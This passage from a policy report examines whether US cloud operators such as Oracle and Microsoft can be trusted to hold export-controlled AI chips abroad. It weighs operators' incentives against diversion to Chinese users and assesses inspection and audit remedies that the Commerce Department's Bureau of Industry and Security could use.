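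These cases suggest that large US operators pose less risk of hardware theft than obscure foreign buyers. G42 is a more demanding comparison, because it also runs large, well-known data centers and has strong reasons to keep its chips in place. No chip thefts from G42's sites are publicly known either, though those sites received their most advanced chips only recently.

#### Why there is no diversion rate

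It would be better to compare the share of chips diverted from US operators with the share diverted from other operators, but the available data do not allow this. Nobody has published how many controlled chips each kind of operator has abroad. The number diverted is even harder to know, because successful smuggling goes undetected. US operators might also look better simply because investigators have concentrated on small companies in Southeast Asia.

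In some cases even the type of operator is unclear. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) lists the owner of the chips at one of the largest AI sites in Johor as unknown. It puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 584,000 H100s. That is more than 20 times Microsoft's licensed total in the UAE. Whether the site is counted as American or foreign could greatly change any regional comparison.

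The answer also depends on what counts as diversion. No chips are known to have physically reached China through a large US operator. But if diversion includes Chinese companies using the chips, Oracle may well have supplied them with more computing power than most smugglers did.

### What operators gain and what they risk

Operators usually make more money when they accept more customers, but they lose less by refusing some when chips are scarce. According to Scott, 97.9 percent of Oracle's AI chips were in use in its latest quarter, and customers renewing contracts were paying 20 percent more than before. Oracle could therefore probably rent ByteDance's machines to someone else. It would have a much stronger incentive to ignore doubts about a customer if half its chips were idle.

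Even a short gap between tenants would hurt Oracle, though. It owed $167 billion in debt and leases in fiscal 2026 and spent $23.7 billion more cash than it brought in. Unlike Nvidia, which is paid when it sells a chip, Oracle has to find renters for years afterward. Oracle is therefore under more financial pressure than a richer company such as Microsoft, and BIS might reasonably watch it more closely.

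Rules that favor American companies create a second incentive. In the subtitle of *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) attacked the AI Diffusion Rule as "Microsoft Regulatory Capture", meaning that a rule supposedly written for the public good would benefit Microsoft. They also predicted "Oracle Tears", because the rule would have capped how much computing power companies like Oracle could add abroad. The Information's *Nvidia, Oracle Race to Get AI Chips Out of U.S.* reported that, before the cap was due to take effect in May 2025, Oracle asked some suppliers to ship unfinished machines out of the United States for assembly overseas. This was legal, and BIS never enforced the cap, but the request shows an operator trying to do as much as possible before a rule could stop it.

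The November rule has probably made Oracle more careful. It threatens Oracle's business with ByteDance, but it also lets Oracle bring chips into Malaysia without a license, while local rivals have to apply for one. That advantage gives Oracle more to lose from a scandal. Amazon and Microsoft have even less reason to risk one, because their business at home is much larger than any likely profit from Chinese customers abroad.

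However, the risk only deters an operator that expects to be caught. Individual employees also have their own incentives: a salesperson in Singapore may earn a commission on a large order this year, while any penalty would fall on the company years later.

### The case for and against

Supporters of the model argue that American companies have a lot to lose and that someone can check on them. David Sacks's "trust but verify" argument was of this kind. Lutnick mainly argued for spreading American technology under American management. Microsoft says it earned its UAE licenses by meeting strict security conditions. All of them have an interest in the conclusion, but the lack of known thefts and the speed with which Oracle dropped Tencent support their case.

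Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, objects to sending so many chips abroad. According to Il Foglio, he argued in July that the UAE rule would worsen an already severe chip shortage and slow AI development in the United States. His warning of a "back door for China" was mainly about G42, but his argument about shortages applies equally to chips that Microsoft sends to Abu Dhabi. That argument is weaker if American customers use those chips remotely, as many probably will.

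Senators wrote to the Commerce Department on November 12 about a different gap, the US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as well as about remote access and smuggling. The November rule probably did not affect ByteDance's chip rentals in Virginia, where SemiAnalysis analysts believe the company has large deals with Oracle.

President Trump has recently sounded more like a critic than a supporter of US companies operating these chips abroad. On November 20, he said his administration was keeping data centers out of other countries "because China will take all of them", according to EconoTimes. He promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details, and said he had not briefed his officials. Taken literally, his statement would end this arrangement, including the exemptions his administration created in July and on November 19. He was more likely speaking loosely, but operators planning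 billions of dollars of construction cannot be sure.

### What inspectors and auditors could catch

BIS has few people for this work. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, including one in Singapore who covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In 2023 it carried out a record number of end-use checks, which are visits to see whether exported goods are where they should be. There were more than 1,500, covering every kind of product BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026, less than the $303 million the administration had requested. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Johor site alone at $17.9 billion.

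Counting servers doesn't take many people if BIS does it well. Suppose the Johor site's chips were all B300s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, with eight in a server:

- 584,000 ÷ 2.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 29,000 servers

At one minute per server, one inspector would need about 12 working weeks to check every server. Checking 300 at random would take five hours and give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing if 1 percent of the servers were gone (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The inspector would have to choose the servers, open some of them to make sure the chips were still inside, and come back unannounced. A check of this size would probably miss a theft of only 30 servers.

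Identifying a Chinese tenant requires comparing the operator's billing records with evidence of who owns its customers, including those who come through resellers. Counting chips cannot provide this information. An outside auditor could make the comparison for a large US operator without reading customers' files. The table gives a rough judgment of what each proposed remedy would achieve.

| Remedy | Missing chips | Hidden Chinese customers | Weak security |
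|---|---|---|---|
| Random, repeated counts of servers | Finds large thefts | No help | Little help |
| Outside audit of customer records | Little help | Finds poor checks; may miss good forgeries | Little help |
| Outside security audit | Some help | Little help | Finds known weaknesses |
| Publishing license conditions | Lets outsiders judge the rules | Same | Same, if attackers learn nothing useful |
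| More BIS officers abroad | More visits and better local contacts | More tips and interviews | Little help |

The easiest remedy would be for BIS to publish its conditions on customers and reporting while withholding details such as camera positions. But Microsoft no longer needs a license in the UAE, so BIS would need another legal basis for any conditions there. The November rule offers a model. It requires monthly reports on chips that go to American companies in the five newly restricted countries, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS could require similar reports, and a yearly outside audit, from every company on the UAE list.

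An auditor has reason to go easy on an operator that chooses it, pays it and receives the only copy of its report. The Pentagon's audit of Microsoft's escorts is a better precedent because the customer demanded it. BIS could go further by approving the auditors, getting their reports directly and publishing a summary. The Cyber Safety Review Board published usefully detailed findings on Microsoft, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, so there may be nobody to write a similar report about the next failure.
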